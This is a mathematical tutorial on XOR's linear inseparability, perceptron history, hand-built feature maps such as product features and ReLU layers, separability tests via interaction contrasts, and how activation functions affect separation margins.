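# How a Nonlinear Feature Map Makes XOR Linearly Separable, and What the Activation Function Changes

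## XOR, linear readouts and why no line works

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the function of two true-or-false inputs that is true when exactly one of them is true. No weighted sum of the two inputs, cut off at a threshold, can reproduce it. A neural network can compute XOR only if it first transforms the inputs nonlinearly, so XOR is a small, fully checkable test of what that transformation contributes.

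XOR equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ when false is coded as 0 and true as 1. The other common coding uses −1 for false and +1 for true. XOR then equals −x₁x₂, because the product of the inputs is negative exactly when they differ.

| Inputs as 0/1 | XOR as 0/1 | Inputs as ±1 | XOR as ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1, −1 | −1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | −1, +1 | +1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | +1, −1 | +1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | +1, +1 | −1 |

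The 0/1 inputs form the corners of a unit square, with (0,0) at the bottom left and (1,1) at the top right. XOR is true at the top-left and bottom-right corners and false at the other two, so each corner shares its class only with the diagonally opposite corner. The ±1 coding gives the same pattern on a square with sides of length 2, centred at the origin.

### Linear readouts

A linear readout multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. For two inputs, the total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. For example, the readout x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 computes AND, which is true only when both inputs are true. Its totals at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so only (1,1) is positive.

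The points where the total is zero form a line. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, give its slope as −w₁/w₂ and its intercept as −b/w₂. For AND, the slope is −1 and the intercept is 1.5. w₁, w₂ and b also determine which side of the line is positive. The arithmetic is the same with more inputs, but the line becomes a plane with three inputs and a hyperplane with more than three.

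Two classes are linearly separable when some linear readout classifies every point correctly, as one can for AND. A readout's margin is the distance from its separating line to the nearest point of either class. For AND and the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, the margin is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Multiplying both weights and the constant by ten makes every total ten times larger but doesn't change the margin, so a large total on its own doesn't mean the points are far from the line.

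### Two proofs that no line separates XOR

Suppose some readout did compute XOR in the 0/1 coding. Its totals at the four corners would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- at (0,0), b < 0
- at (1,0), w₁ + b > 0
- at (0,1), w₂ + b > 0
- at (1,1), w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the outer two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no choice of weights and constant can satisfy all four. The contradiction is easier to see in the ±1 coding, where the weights cancel along each diagonal and both sums equal 2b, so b would have to be both positive and negative. The negation of XOR (often written XNOR) reverses all four inequalities and leads to the same contradiction, so no line can separate it either.

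The other proof is geometric. The two false corners of XOR are the ends of one diagonal of the square, and the two true corners are the ends of the other. Both diagonals have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). A linear readout's total at a midpoint is the average of its totals at the two ends. To separate the true corners from the false ones, the total at (0.5, 0.5) would have to be both negative, as the average of two negative totals at the false corners, and positive, as the average of two positive totals at the true corners.

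This version shows that XOR doesn't depend on the exact square. Even if the square is stretched or tilted, or its corners are moved slightly, no line separates the classes as long as the segment joining the true points still crosses the segment joining the false ones. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) treats this as a case of a more general result. By Radon's theorem, any four points in the plane can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet, so every set of four points has at least one labelling that no line can separate. Three points that do not lie on one line have no such labelling.

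### How close a line can get

The four corners of the square can be labelled true or false in 16 ways. Two of these labellings give every corner the same label. Four make a single corner true, four make a single corner false, and four make one side of the square true and the opposite side false. A line can produce all 14 of these labellings, which matches the count Widrow and Lehr report for a single threshold unit with two inputs. No line can produce the remaining two, XOR and its negation. The separable proportion is this high only because there are so few inputs. With four inputs, 1,882 of the 65,536 possible labellings are separable.

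On XOR, the best line classifies three of the four corners correctly. For instance, the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 separates (0,0) from the other three corners, so it misclassifies only (1,1). Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar express this limit as a minimum error of 1/4 when the four corners are equally frequent.

That condition matters when measuring accuracy on real data, because a line can always put its single mistake on the rarest corner. This is possible because changing the label of any one corner makes XOR linearly separable. If one corner supplies only 5% of the examples, a linear readout of the raw inputs can reach 95% accuracy without computing XOR. The fitting method also matters. When the corners are equally frequent, neither input correlates with XOR, so a least-squares fit in the ±1 coding gives zero for both weights and the constant. Its output is then zero everywhere, which predicts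 neither label. On balanced corners, any accuracy from 50% to 75% is therefore consistent with inputs from which XOR can't be read linearly.

### Hidden units, and why affine layers change nothing

A linear readout can compute XOR if it is applied to the outputs of hidden units instead of the raw inputs. A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called its bias, and passes the result through a one-variable function σ, its activation function, so its output is σ(w·x + b). It is called hidden because its output goes to other units instead of leaving the network. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) gives two typical activation functions: ReLU, which is max(0, z), and the sigmoid, which is 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

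A ReLU unit with both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −1 outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 at (1,1) and 0 at the other corners. A unit with the same weights and a bias of 0 outputs 0 at (0,0), 1 at (0,1) and (1,0), and 2 at (1,1), so the bias sets how large x₁ + x₂ must be before the output rises above 0. Together, the two units form a hidden layer of width 2, where width is the number of units in the layer. The layer is a feature map, a function h that turns an input x into a vector of features h(x). With the zero-bias unit listed first, h maps (0,0) to (0,0) and (1,1) to (2,1).

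Authors count layers differently. Mukherjee and Talukdar count only hidden layers, so they would call a network with this hidden layer and a readout a 1-layer network. They note that many others also count the readout and call the same network a 2-layer network.

A hidden layer can make XOR linearly separable, but only if its activation function bends. Suppose that σ leaves its argument unchanged. The layer then computes an affine function, meaning a matrix product plus a constant vector, h(x) = W₁x + b₁. A second affine layer on top gives

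W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is again one matrix times x plus one constant vector. The same step absorbs a third layer, and a hundredth. A readout at the end of the stack is therefore a linear readout of x₁ and x₂ in disguise, and it gets at most three corners right.

Widening the layers of an affine stack doesn't make XOR linearly separable either, even though it can move the four corners into a higher-dimensional space. The midpoint argument still applies, because affine maps send midpoints to midpoints. For example, the map that sends (x₁, x₂) to the three features x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 3x₁ + 1 takes the false corners to (0, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 4), and the true corners to (1, 1, 4) and (1, −1, 1). Both pairs have the midpoint (1, 0, 2.5). Even with a thousand affine features, the corners would form a parallelogram, or collapse to a line segment or a point, and the two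 pairs would still share a midpoint.

A network with a nonlinear activation function can have the same problem. If a ReLU unit has weights of 1 and a bias of 5, the input to its ReLU is at least 5 at every corner of the 0/1 square, so the unit computes the affine function x₁ + x₂ + 5 on all four points.

### From Rosenblatt's perceptron to backpropagation

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958. It classifies inputs by comparing a weighted sum to a threshold, and it learns the weights from examples. The learning rule changes the weights only when the perceptron gives the wrong sign, adding the input vector if the right answer was positive and subtracting it if the right answer was negative. Albert Novikoff proved in 1962 that this procedure stops if the classes are linearly separable. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar state the bound as at most (R/γ)² mistakes,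 where R is the length of the longest input vector and γ is the margin. For AND, with the constant treated as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, the readout x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 gives a bound of 51 mistakes.

XOR has no margin, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it. The university course notes *The XOR Problem* include a run of the rule that makes 100 passes over the four corners. Every pass had at least one mistake, and each of the last ten had a mistake on all four corners. A line can classify three of the corners correctly, but the rule has no tendency to settle on such a line.

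*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) defines a perceptron more broadly than as a linear readout of raw inputs, a point the usual story usually gets wrong. Its perceptron has a fixed set of "partial predicates", each a yes-or-no function of some part of the input, and compares a weighted sum of them with a threshold. Given the three predicates "x₁ is on", "x₂ is on" and "both are on", with weights 1, 1 and −2, such a perceptron computes XOR. The book's negative theorems apply to perceptrons whose partial predicates are restricted.

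Minsky and Papert prove that a perceptron cannot determine whether a drawn figure is connected if each of its predicates is restricted to a small patch of the image. Their proof uses the same argument as the one for XOR. They take four long figures that differ only at the left and right ends. Changing either end alone turns a disconnected figure into a connected one, but changing both leaves it disconnected. No predicate covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the total add up. If each change alone raises the total above the threshold, both together raise it further, and the perceptron classifies a disconnected figure as connected.

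Another restriction limits how many input points any one predicate may depend on, a number the book calls the perceptron's order. Parity, which is whether an odd number of points are on, requires an order equal to the total number of points. Liu (2023) retraces the proof in *Reading Perceptrons*. Averaging the perceptron's weighted sum over every reordering of the points gives a polynomial in the number of points that are on, with a degree no higher than the order. Parity changes each time that number goes up by one, so the polynomial must cross the threshold as many times as there are points, and its degree must be at least that large. XOR is parity on two points, so the lowest order that can compute it is 2.

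These results do not show that neural networks cannot compute XOR, although many people read the book that way. The book's central results concern parity and connectedness, and XOR is just the two-point case of parity, so *The XOR Problem* is wrong to call the XOR proof the book's "centerpiece". On networks with more layers, the book offers an opinion. In a passage Liu quotes, Minsky and Papert grant that threshold units can make up a universal computer, but describe as an "intuitive judgment" their view that the multilayer extension is "sterile", to be confirmed or rejected by research. In the essay *One AI or Many?*, on the Daily Papert site, Papert later recounted, without endorsing it, the version told by connectionists, the researchers who model the mind with neural networks. In that version, the book had demonstrated "something much less" than the death of neural nets, and had misled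 readers by suggesting that one-layer perceptrons were the heart of the field. Papert found a "fairy-tale tone" in the way connectionists described the period.

In 1969 the field lacked a dependable way to learn the hidden units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) supplied one in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a report that became a book chapter in 1986. They credit Minsky and Papert with pointing out that a large enough hidden layer can always recode the inputs suitably. They contributed backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from the output to compute how much each weight contributed to the error. It needs the activation function's derivative, which rules out the hard threshold, and linear hidden units would have given no advantage, so they mostly used the sigmoid. XOR was their opening example. In the solution they print, a network with one hidden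 unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output learned the function in 558 passes through the four patterns. The hidden unit turned on only at (0,0), where it switched the output off.

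## Building a separating feature map by hand

Backpropagation finds hidden units by adjusting weights until the errors shrink. XOR has only four input patterns, so a person can also write the hidden units down and check them on paper. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), describes hand-designed features as the dominant approach before deep learning and says they required decades of effort for each task. Designing them for XOR takes minutes, and the same algebra tests exactly whether any feature map, including a learned one, makes XOR linearly separable.

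### The segment condition

A feature map h sends the four corners of the square to four points, their images. A linear readout of h can compute XOR if and only if the segment joining the images of the two false corners does not meet the segment joining the images of the two true corners. If two images coincide, the segment joining them is a single point.

The "only if" half is the earlier midpoint argument, which works for any point the two segments share. A readout's total changes linearly along a segment, so if the readout separates the classes, its total is negative along one segment and positive along the other, which is impossible at a shared point.

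For the "if" half, suppose the segments do not meet. A shortest line between them then has length D greater than zero. The plane that cuts this line in half at right angles has one segment on each side, so it separates the classes with a margin of D/2. No other plane has a larger margin, because every separating plane crosses the shortest line, so at least one end of that line is within D/2 of the plane.

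Whether the XOR points are linearly separable depends on the feature map h as much as on XOR. Oregon State University's course notes *Insperable Case and Feature Engineering* state that, strictly speaking, any dataset is separable only with respect to a particular feature map.

### The interaction contrast

With more than three features, nobody can see whether two segments meet, but one vector settles most cases. Write + and − for the two values of an input, in either coding. The interaction contrast of h is

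Δ = h(+,+) + h(−,−) − h(+,−) − h(−,+).

The same four terms, regrouped as [h(+,+) − h(+,−)] − [h(−,+) − h(−,−)], give the effect of the second input when the first is on, minus its effect when the first is off. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that linear models fail because XOR's output must rise with x₂ when x₁ is 0 and fall with x₂ when x₁ is 1, while a linear model applies the same coefficient to x₂ in both cases.

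Any map that adds up separate effects of the two inputs, h(x) = f(x₁) + g(x₂), has Δ = 0, however sharply f and g bend. Squaring or exponentiating each input on its own therefore gains nothing. In the 0/1 coding, Δ is also the coefficient of the product x₁x₂, because every function on the four corners equals

h(0,0) + x₁[h(1,0) − h(0,0)] + x₂[h(0,1) − h(0,0)] + x₁x₂Δ.

So every feature map that makes XOR readable contains the product in some form, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose.

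The contrast tells how far apart the two segments' midpoints are: the vector from the true midpoint to the false one is Δ/2. Whether the segments meet also depends on their directions and lengths, which are the within-class differences d₀ = h(+,+) − h(−,−) for the false class and d₁ = h(+,−) − h(−,+) for the true class. A point on either segment is its midpoint plus at most half of its difference vector, in one direction or the other. Setting a point on one segment equal to a point on the other and rearranging gives the full test. The segments meet exactly when

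Δ = p·d₀ + q·d₁ for some p and q between −1 and 1.

Three cases follow.

- If Δ is zero, p = q = 0 solves the equation. The midpoints coincide, and no readout computes XOR.
- If Δ lies outside the span of d₀ and d₁, meaning that no weighted sum of the two equals Δ, the equation has no solution and XOR is readable.
- If Δ is nonzero but lies inside the span, the sizes of p and q decide. When d₀ and d₁ point along different lines, p and q are unique, and XOR is readable if either of them is larger than 1 in absolute value. When d₀ and d₁ are parallel, all four images lie on one line, and it is enough to look at whether the two intervals overlap.

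Let r be the length of the part of Δ that is perpendicular to both d₀ and d₁. By the same calculation, the best readout has a margin of at least r/4, and the margin is exactly r/4 if the rest of Δ equals pd₀ + qd₁ for some p and q between −1 and 1.

The third case is easy to overlook because a nonzero contrast suggests that the map separates the classes. Take a layer of two ReLU units on 0/1 inputs, max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1). It leaves (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) in place and sends (1,1) to (1,2), so the contrast is (0,1). With d₀ = (1,2) and d₁ = (1,−1), the solution is p = 1/3 and q = −1/3. The segments therefore cross, at (1/3, 2/3), and no line separates the classes.

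In the plane, the direction of the contrast matters as well as its size. To make the images separable, the fourth corner has to cross the line through the two true images. Moving it up by a thousand would enlarge the contrast but only take the corner further from the line, on the side where it already is. Moving it down by three, to (1,−2), gives a contrast of (0,−3), with p = 3 and q = −3, and the readout x + y − 0.5 then classifies all four images correctly.

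### Adding the product

The most direct feature map includes the product of the inputs as a feature. In the ±1 coding, this map is h(x) = (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). It sends the false corners to (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), and the true corners to (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1). Readout weights of 0, 0 and −1 with a constant of 0 give −1 at both false corners and +1 at both true ones, with a margin of 1. The contrast Δ, which is the sum of the false corners' feature vectors minus the sum of the true corners', is (0, 0, 4). The within-class differences, (2, 2, 0) and (2, −2, 0), have a third component of zero, so Δ is perpendicular to both.

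The four images are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, with every pair 2√2 apart. No plane contains all four, so a linear readout can produce all 16 labellings of the square's corners, including XOR and its negation, which no line could separate.

Oregon State University points out that the perceptron guarantee applies again, with feature vectors in place of the raw inputs. The longest feature vector has a squared length of 3 and the margin is 1, so the rule can make at most three mistakes. Starting from zero weights and going through the corners in the order (+,+), (+,−), (−,−), (−,+), it makes two mistakes, both at corners where XOR is false, and stops at the weights (0, 0, −2).

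With a and b for the inputs in the 0/1 coding, the same function is

XOR = a + b − 2ab.

The sum a + b counts the true inputs, so it equals XOR except at (1,1), where it is 2 instead of 0. Subtracting 2ab corrects this, since 2ab is 2 at (1,1) and 0 at the other corners. Substituting x₁ = 2a − 1 and x₂ = 2b − 1 into −x₁x₂ gives 2(a + b − 2ab) − 1, so the two formulas are equivalent after converting 0/1 values to ±1.

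The coding still affects the margin. With the features (a, b, ab), the best readout is a + b − 2ab − 0.5, and its margin is 0.5/√6, or about 0.20, a fifth of the margin with the ±1 coding. A factor of two comes from the smaller square of inputs. The rest comes from the product feature, because x₁x₂ separates the classes by itself in the ±1 coding, while ab is AND, so the readout has to combine all three features and the separating plane tilts. Someone adding product features by hand should centre the inputs first.

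Any feature g with nonzero contrast can serve as the third feature alongside the two raw inputs; it does not have to be a product. The raw inputs have no contrast, so the first two entries of Δ are zero. In those entries, d₀ is a multiple of (1, 1) and d₁ is a multiple of (1, −1), so a weighted sum of d₀ and d₁ is zero there only if both weights are zero. Since g's contrast makes the third entry of Δ nonzero, Δ lies outside the span of d₀ and d₁, and XOR is readable. Adding x₂ as a third feature makes the failed two-ReLU layer above work, even though x₂ has no contrast.

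The XOR network that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams printed needed only one hidden unit because its output also used the raw inputs, a and b. If the hidden feature g is 1 at (0,0), as their unit was, and 0 at the other corners, the readout 1.5 − a − b − 2g gives −0.5 where XOR is false and 0.5 where it is true.

### Threshold units for OR and AND

XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false, and a single threshold unit can compute each of these. Let u(z) be 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For 0/1 inputs, lecture slides from the University of Illinois give OR as u(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) and AND as u(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5). The feature map (OR, AND) sends (0,0) to (0,0), both true corners, (0,1) and (1,0), to (1,0), and (1,1) to (1,1). The readout OR − AND − 0.5 is 0.5 at the true corners and −0.5 at the other two, with a margin of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. The contrast is (−1, 1). Since the true corners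 map to the same point, d₁ is zero, and d₀ = (1, 1) is perpendicular to Δ.

The slides pair AND with the negation of OR, u(0.5 − x₁ − x₂), and take XOR to be true when neither unit is on. Replacing OR with 1 − OR only reflects the points in feature space, so the margin stays at 0.35. Lecture notes from Columbia University use thresholds throughout their XOR network, including at the output, where the threshold converts the readout's sum to 0 or 1.

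The biases of −0.5 and −1.5 put each step halfway between two values that x₁ + x₂ can take. Vu-Quoc and Humer (2023), in *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics*, use 0 and −1 instead and find the same readout weights, 1 and −1. Those biases leave three of the four corners exactly on a step, so their solution works only if the step function is 0 at zero. Under the other common convention, where it is 1 at zero, (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) all map to the same point, so no readout can compute XOR.

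### Two ReLU units

Goodfellow and colleagues use h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the two hidden units from the earlier example. Their textbook gives the weights without deriving them, but Vu-Quoc and Humer explain where the numbers come from.

Both units have input weights of 1 and 1, so the two true corners, (0,1) and (1,0), map to the same point. Before the ReLU, the three resulting points lie on a line: (0,0) maps to (0,−1), the true corners map to (1,0), and (1,1) maps to (2,1). Along this line, the readout would have to rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0, which no linear function does. The second unit's bias of −1 makes its value negative at (0,0), and the ReLU replaces that value with 0. This moves (0,−1) to (0,0) and leaves the other two points unchanged. The three points now form a triangle, and h₁ − 2h₂ equals 0, 1 and 0 on them.

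The feature map h(x) = (ReLU(x₁ + x₂), ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)) sends (0, 0) to (0, 0), both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to (1, 0), and (1, 1) to (2, 1). The expression h₁ − 2h₂ therefore equals 0 when XOR is 0 and 1 when XOR is 1. Subtracting 0.5 gives a linear readout that separates the classes by sign, with a margin of 0.5/√5, or about 0.22. A readout that is constant on each class exists because the contrast Δ = h(0, 0) + h(1, 1) − h(0, 1) − h(1, 0) = (0, 1) is not a multiple of d₀ = (2, 1), the only nonzero difference between two points in the same class.

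The weight of −2 comes from writing XOR as OR minus AND. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, list small ReLU circuits that reproduce logic gates exactly on 0/1 inputs. For two inputs, AND is h₂ and OR is h₁ − h₂, where subtracting h₂ keeps OR from reaching 2 at (1,1). OR minus AND is then h₁ − 2h₂. At the four corners, h₁ equals a + b and h₂ equals ab, so this is again a + b − 2ab.

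The pattern extends to parity. If s is the number of true inputs out of r, then

max(0, s) − 2max(0, s − 1) + 2max(0, s − 2) − …, with r terms in all,

runs 0, 1, 0, 1 as s goes up, so r units are enough. Ghoukasian and Kratsios put these circuits to practical use. Their algorithm learns a logical formula from part of a truth table and then compiles the formula into a ReLU network, gate by gate, so that a reader can tell which units compute what. They warn that further training of the compiled network need not preserve that correspondence.

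Other activation functions can replace the ReLU in this layer, but the margins differ greatly. With the sigmoid and the same hidden weights, Vu-Quoc and Humer find readout weights of about 24.6 and −20.3 and a constant of −6.8, for outputs of 0 and 1. The weights are large because the sigmoid leaves the three points nearly on a line, and the margin is only 0.016. They conjecture that every activation function in the usual catalogues would move the three points off a line, but the step function that is 1 at zero is an exception.

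### Four ReLU units

On ±1 inputs, |x₁ + x₂| is 2 when the inputs agree and 0 when they differ, and |x₁ − x₂| is the reverse. So |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| equals 2x₁x₂, which is 2 when XOR is false and −2 when it is true. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). The expression takes four units with no biases, and their weighted inputs are x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁.

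Exactly one unit is on at each corner. The false corners map to (2,0,0,0) and (0,2,0,0), and the true corners map to (0,0,2,0) and (0,0,0,2). The readout h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂ separates them with a margin of 1. The contrast is (2, 2, −2, −2), which is perpendicular to both within-class differences. Every pair of images is 2√2 apart, so they form the same tetrahedron that the product feature produced, now rotated into four-dimensional space.

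The first two units are enough to separate the classes. They map both true corners to (0,0) and the false corners to (2,0) and (0,2), with a margin of about 0.71. Adding the other two units raises the margin to 1 and keeps all four corners distinct.

| Feature map | Images of false corners | Images of true corners | Readout | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₁x₂ (±1 inputs) | (1,1,1), (−1,−1,1) | (1,−1,−1), (−1,1,−1) | −h₃ | 1 |
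| OR, AND (0/1 inputs) | (0,0), (1,1) | (1,0) for both | h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Two ReLU units (0/1 inputs) | (0,0), (2,1) | (1,0) for both | h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Four ReLU units (±1 inputs) | (2,0,0,0), (0,2,0,0) | (0,0,2,0), (0,0,0,2) | h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂ | 1 |

These margins are not directly comparable, because doubling every feature doubles the margin. To remove the effect of scale, we can divide each margin by the largest distance between any two mapped inputs, which gives 0.35, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.35, in the order of the table. The two-ReLU map, the usual textbook example, has the smallest margin of the four by this measure.

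The maps also classify inputs away from the corners differently. The threshold map and the two-ReLU map depend only on x₁ + x₂, so both predict "true" in a diagonal band where the sum is between 0.5 and 1.5. Adding 0.4 to both coordinates of the corner (1,0) gives (1.4, 0.4), whose sum of 1.8 makes the prediction false. The product and the four-ReLU map divide the inputs into quadrants, so they still classify this point correctly because each coordinate stays on its own side of the halfway point. On a square with sides of length 1, the nearest mistake is about 0.35 from a corner for the band and 0.5 for the quadrants. No rule can do better than 0.5, because neighbouring corners have different labels and are 1 apart. Ghoukasian and Kratsios guarantee their circuits only for inputs that are exactly 0 or 1.

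### Merging corners and folding the square

These constructions get Δ outside the span of d₀ and d₁ in two ways. Some merge corners of the same class, which shrinks the span. Merging one class to a point makes its difference vector zero, so two features can be enough. Merging both classes makes both vectors zero, so one feature can be enough. Other constructions keep the corners distinct and move them out of a common plane, which takes at least three features.

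In *Origami in N dimensions*, Keup and Helias (2022) explain geometrically how a layer makes data linearly separable. The affine part of the layer only positions the data for the activation function. Each ReLU unit has a flat boundary where its weighted input is zero, and it moves every point on the negative side onto that boundary. If the data occupy all of the layer's dimensions, this squashes points together and loses information. If the layer has unused dimensions and the boundary is tilted into one of them, the points move only in the unused direction, so they stay distinct and the data fold along the boundary. The fold brings an interior part of the data to the outside, where a linear readout can separate it from the rest. A smooth activation function bends the data instead of creasing them, with the same benefit.

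On 0/1 inputs, a layer with the three features x₁, x₂ and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) folds the input square along the diagonal through (0,1) and (1,0), the corners where XOR is true. The half containing (0,0) stays flat, and the other half rises, lifting (1,1) to height 1. The segment between the two false corners now passes above the diagonal instead of crossing it, so a tilted plane can separate the true corners from the false ones. The four corners map to the same points as they did with the features (a, b, ab), because this ReLU unit equals ab at every corner.

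The textbook two-ReLU map uses both mechanisms. Its equal input weights flatten the square onto a line, with the true class in the middle and a false corner at each end. The ReLU then folds the line into the plane. Keup and Helias use nearly the same line, with one class in the middle and the other on both sides, as their simplest example of a fold.

Keup and Helias support the account with a larger problem, in which one class forms a disc and the other surrounds it. One layer of three ReLU units correctly classified all of the inner class and 96.8% of the outer class. A network with layers of width 2 had no unused dimension to fold into. It instead separated the classes by cutting slices off the outer class and pushing them aside, one slice per layer, which took seven layers. They also cite a theorem that one straight cut can separate any straight-sided shapes drawn on a sheet of paper,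 once the sheet is suitably folded. They suspect that a similar result holds for ReLU networks in any number of dimensions, but they do not prove it.

Folding can also replace width with depth. Ghoukasian and Kratsios use a three-ReLU function, due to Matus Telgarsky, that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 over the second, folding the interval in half. Applied once to (x₁ + x₂)/2, it gives XOR. Applied three times to the number of true inputs divided by 8, it gives the parity of eight inputs with layers at most two units wide, while the single-layer version needs eight units.

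A ReLU network applies one affine function in each region of input space where the same units are on. Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, proves that such a network can merge two inputs into the same point in only two ways. The affine function on a region can lose rank and flatten the region, or the network can map two different regions to overlapping sets of outputs. In a single layer, only rank loss is possible, because the set of nonzero outputs identifies the region.

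Beshkov solves XOR each way. The rank solution has two units, max(0, x₂ − x₁ − 0.5) and max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), on 0/1 inputs. This is half of the four-ReLU map with a bias added. Both units are off at both false corners, which therefore go to (0,0), while the true corners go to (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). The overlap solution needs two layers. The first has four units:

- max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
- max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5)
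- max(0, 2.5 − 2x₁ − x₂)
- max(0, 2.5 − x₁ − 2x₂)

The second layer subtracts the second output from the first and the fourth from the third, then applies a ReLU to each difference. The corners where XOR is false, (0,0) and (1,1), start in different regions but both map to (0,0), while (1,0) and (0,1) map to themselves.

Beshkov also proves that a network cannot solve XOR without at least one of the two mechanisms. The proof assumes that the two false corners must receive exactly the same output, which is a stricter requirement than linear readability. In the overlap solution, the first layer's four outputs add up to 5 at each false corner and to 4 at each true corner, so XOR is linearly readable before any points have merged. The second layer makes the representation smaller but no more separable.

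Merging also loses information that XOR doesn't require. The two-ReLU map sends (0,1) and (1,0) to the same point, so no readout, linear or otherwise, can recover x₁ from that point. The folded map keeps both inputs readable alongside XOR, which is a reason to prefer folding when other readouts need the same layer.

### One hidden unit

The maps so far use at least two hidden units, or one unit alongside the raw inputs. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that one ReLU unit alone cannot output XOR. On 0/1 inputs, an output of 0 at (0,0) requires the bias b to be at most 0, and an output of 1 at (1,0) and (0,1) requires both weights to equal 1 − b. The weighted input at (1,1) is then 2 − b, so the unit outputs at least 2 there instead of 0.

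This proof shows that one ReLU unit cannot output XOR's exact values of 0 and 1, but it does not rule out recovering XOR by applying a threshold to the unit's output. The same paper shows that one ReLU unit cannot output OR exactly either, but max(0, x₁ + x₂) followed by a threshold at 0.5 computes OR without error. A threshold doesn't help with XOR, for a reason that applies to every monotone activation function, meaning one that never decreases or never increases.

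Let z be the unit's weighted input including its bias. Since z is an affine function of the inputs, its two values at the false corners have the same midpoint as its two values at the true corners, so whichever pair is further apart encloses the other. A monotone activation function can change the spacing of these values or reverse their order, but the outputs of the inner pair still lie between those of the outer pair or tie with them. With one feature, the segments are intervals on a line, and one contains the other, so they meet. For example, the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) has a contrast of 1, but it outputs 0 at (0,0) and at both true corners, so it computes only AND.

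The sum x₁ + x₂ places the two corners where XOR is true between the two where it is false, and a non-monotone activation function can move the true corners to one side. With σ(z) = z² and 0/1 inputs, the feature h = (x₁ + x₂ − 1)² is 1 at both false corners and 0 at both true ones. The sign of the readout 0.5 − h then gives XOR with a margin of 0.5. The absolute value |x₁ + x₂ − 1| takes the same values at the corners, so it works equally well.

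Any continuous activation function that is not monotone works with the right weights. Such a function has an interval in which it rises above its values at both ends (a hump) or falls below them (a dip). For a hump, let m and n be the leftmost and rightmost points in the interval where the function reaches its maximum, which may be the same point. With a small ε > 0, a bias of m − ε, and weights of ε and n − m + ε, the 0/1 inputs for which XOR is true give z = m and z = n, where the function is at its maximum. The inputs for which XOR is false give z = m − ε and z = n + ε, where the function is lower, so a threshold just below the maximum separates the two classes. For a dip, the same weights work with the signs of the readout reversed.

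## Choosing the activation function

A hidden layer can make XOR linearly separable only if at least one of its units has a nonzero interaction contrast. This contrast depends on the unit's weights, bias and activation function, and for ±1 inputs it can be calculated from them with one formula.

### The contrast of one unit

Take a unit σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), and let s = w₁ + w₂ and t = w₁ − w₂. The weighted input is b + s at (1, 1), b − s at (−1, −1), b + t at (1, −1) and b − t at (−1, 1). The contrast is therefore

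Δ = σ(b + s) + σ(b − s) − σ(b + t) − σ(b − t).

Any function σ splits into an even part and an odd part around b. The even part, e(z) = [σ(b + z) + σ(b − z)]/2, stays the same when z is replaced by −z, and the odd part changes sign. The odd part therefore cancels in the formula, leaving Δ = 2[e(s) − e(t)], so a unit has contrast exactly when e(s) ≠ e(t).

An affine σ has a constant even part, so its contrast is zero, and adding an affine function to any activation function leaves the contrast unchanged. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope α instead of replacing them with 0. It equals αz + (1 − α)max(0, z), so its contrast is 1 − α times that of ReLU.

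ReLU is z/2 + |z|/2. Without a bias, its contrast is |s| − |t|. With a bias, it is

Δ = max(|s|, |b|) − max(|t|, |b|).

The larger of |s| and |t| is |w₁| + |w₂|. When |b| is at least that large, no two corners lie on opposite sides of ReLU's kink, so the contrast is exactly zero.

The table gives Δ for a unit with weights (1, 1), so s = 2 and t = 0. GELU, SiLU and softplus are smooth variants of ReLU. GELU is z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, SiLU is z times the sigmoid of z, and softplus is log(1 + e^z).

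| Activation function | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GELU | 1.91 | 1.15 | −0.15 |
| SiLU | 1.52 | 1.13 | −0.02 |
| Softplus | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Square | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cosine | −2.83 | −1.53 | 2.80 |
| Sine | 0 | −2.38 | −0.40 |
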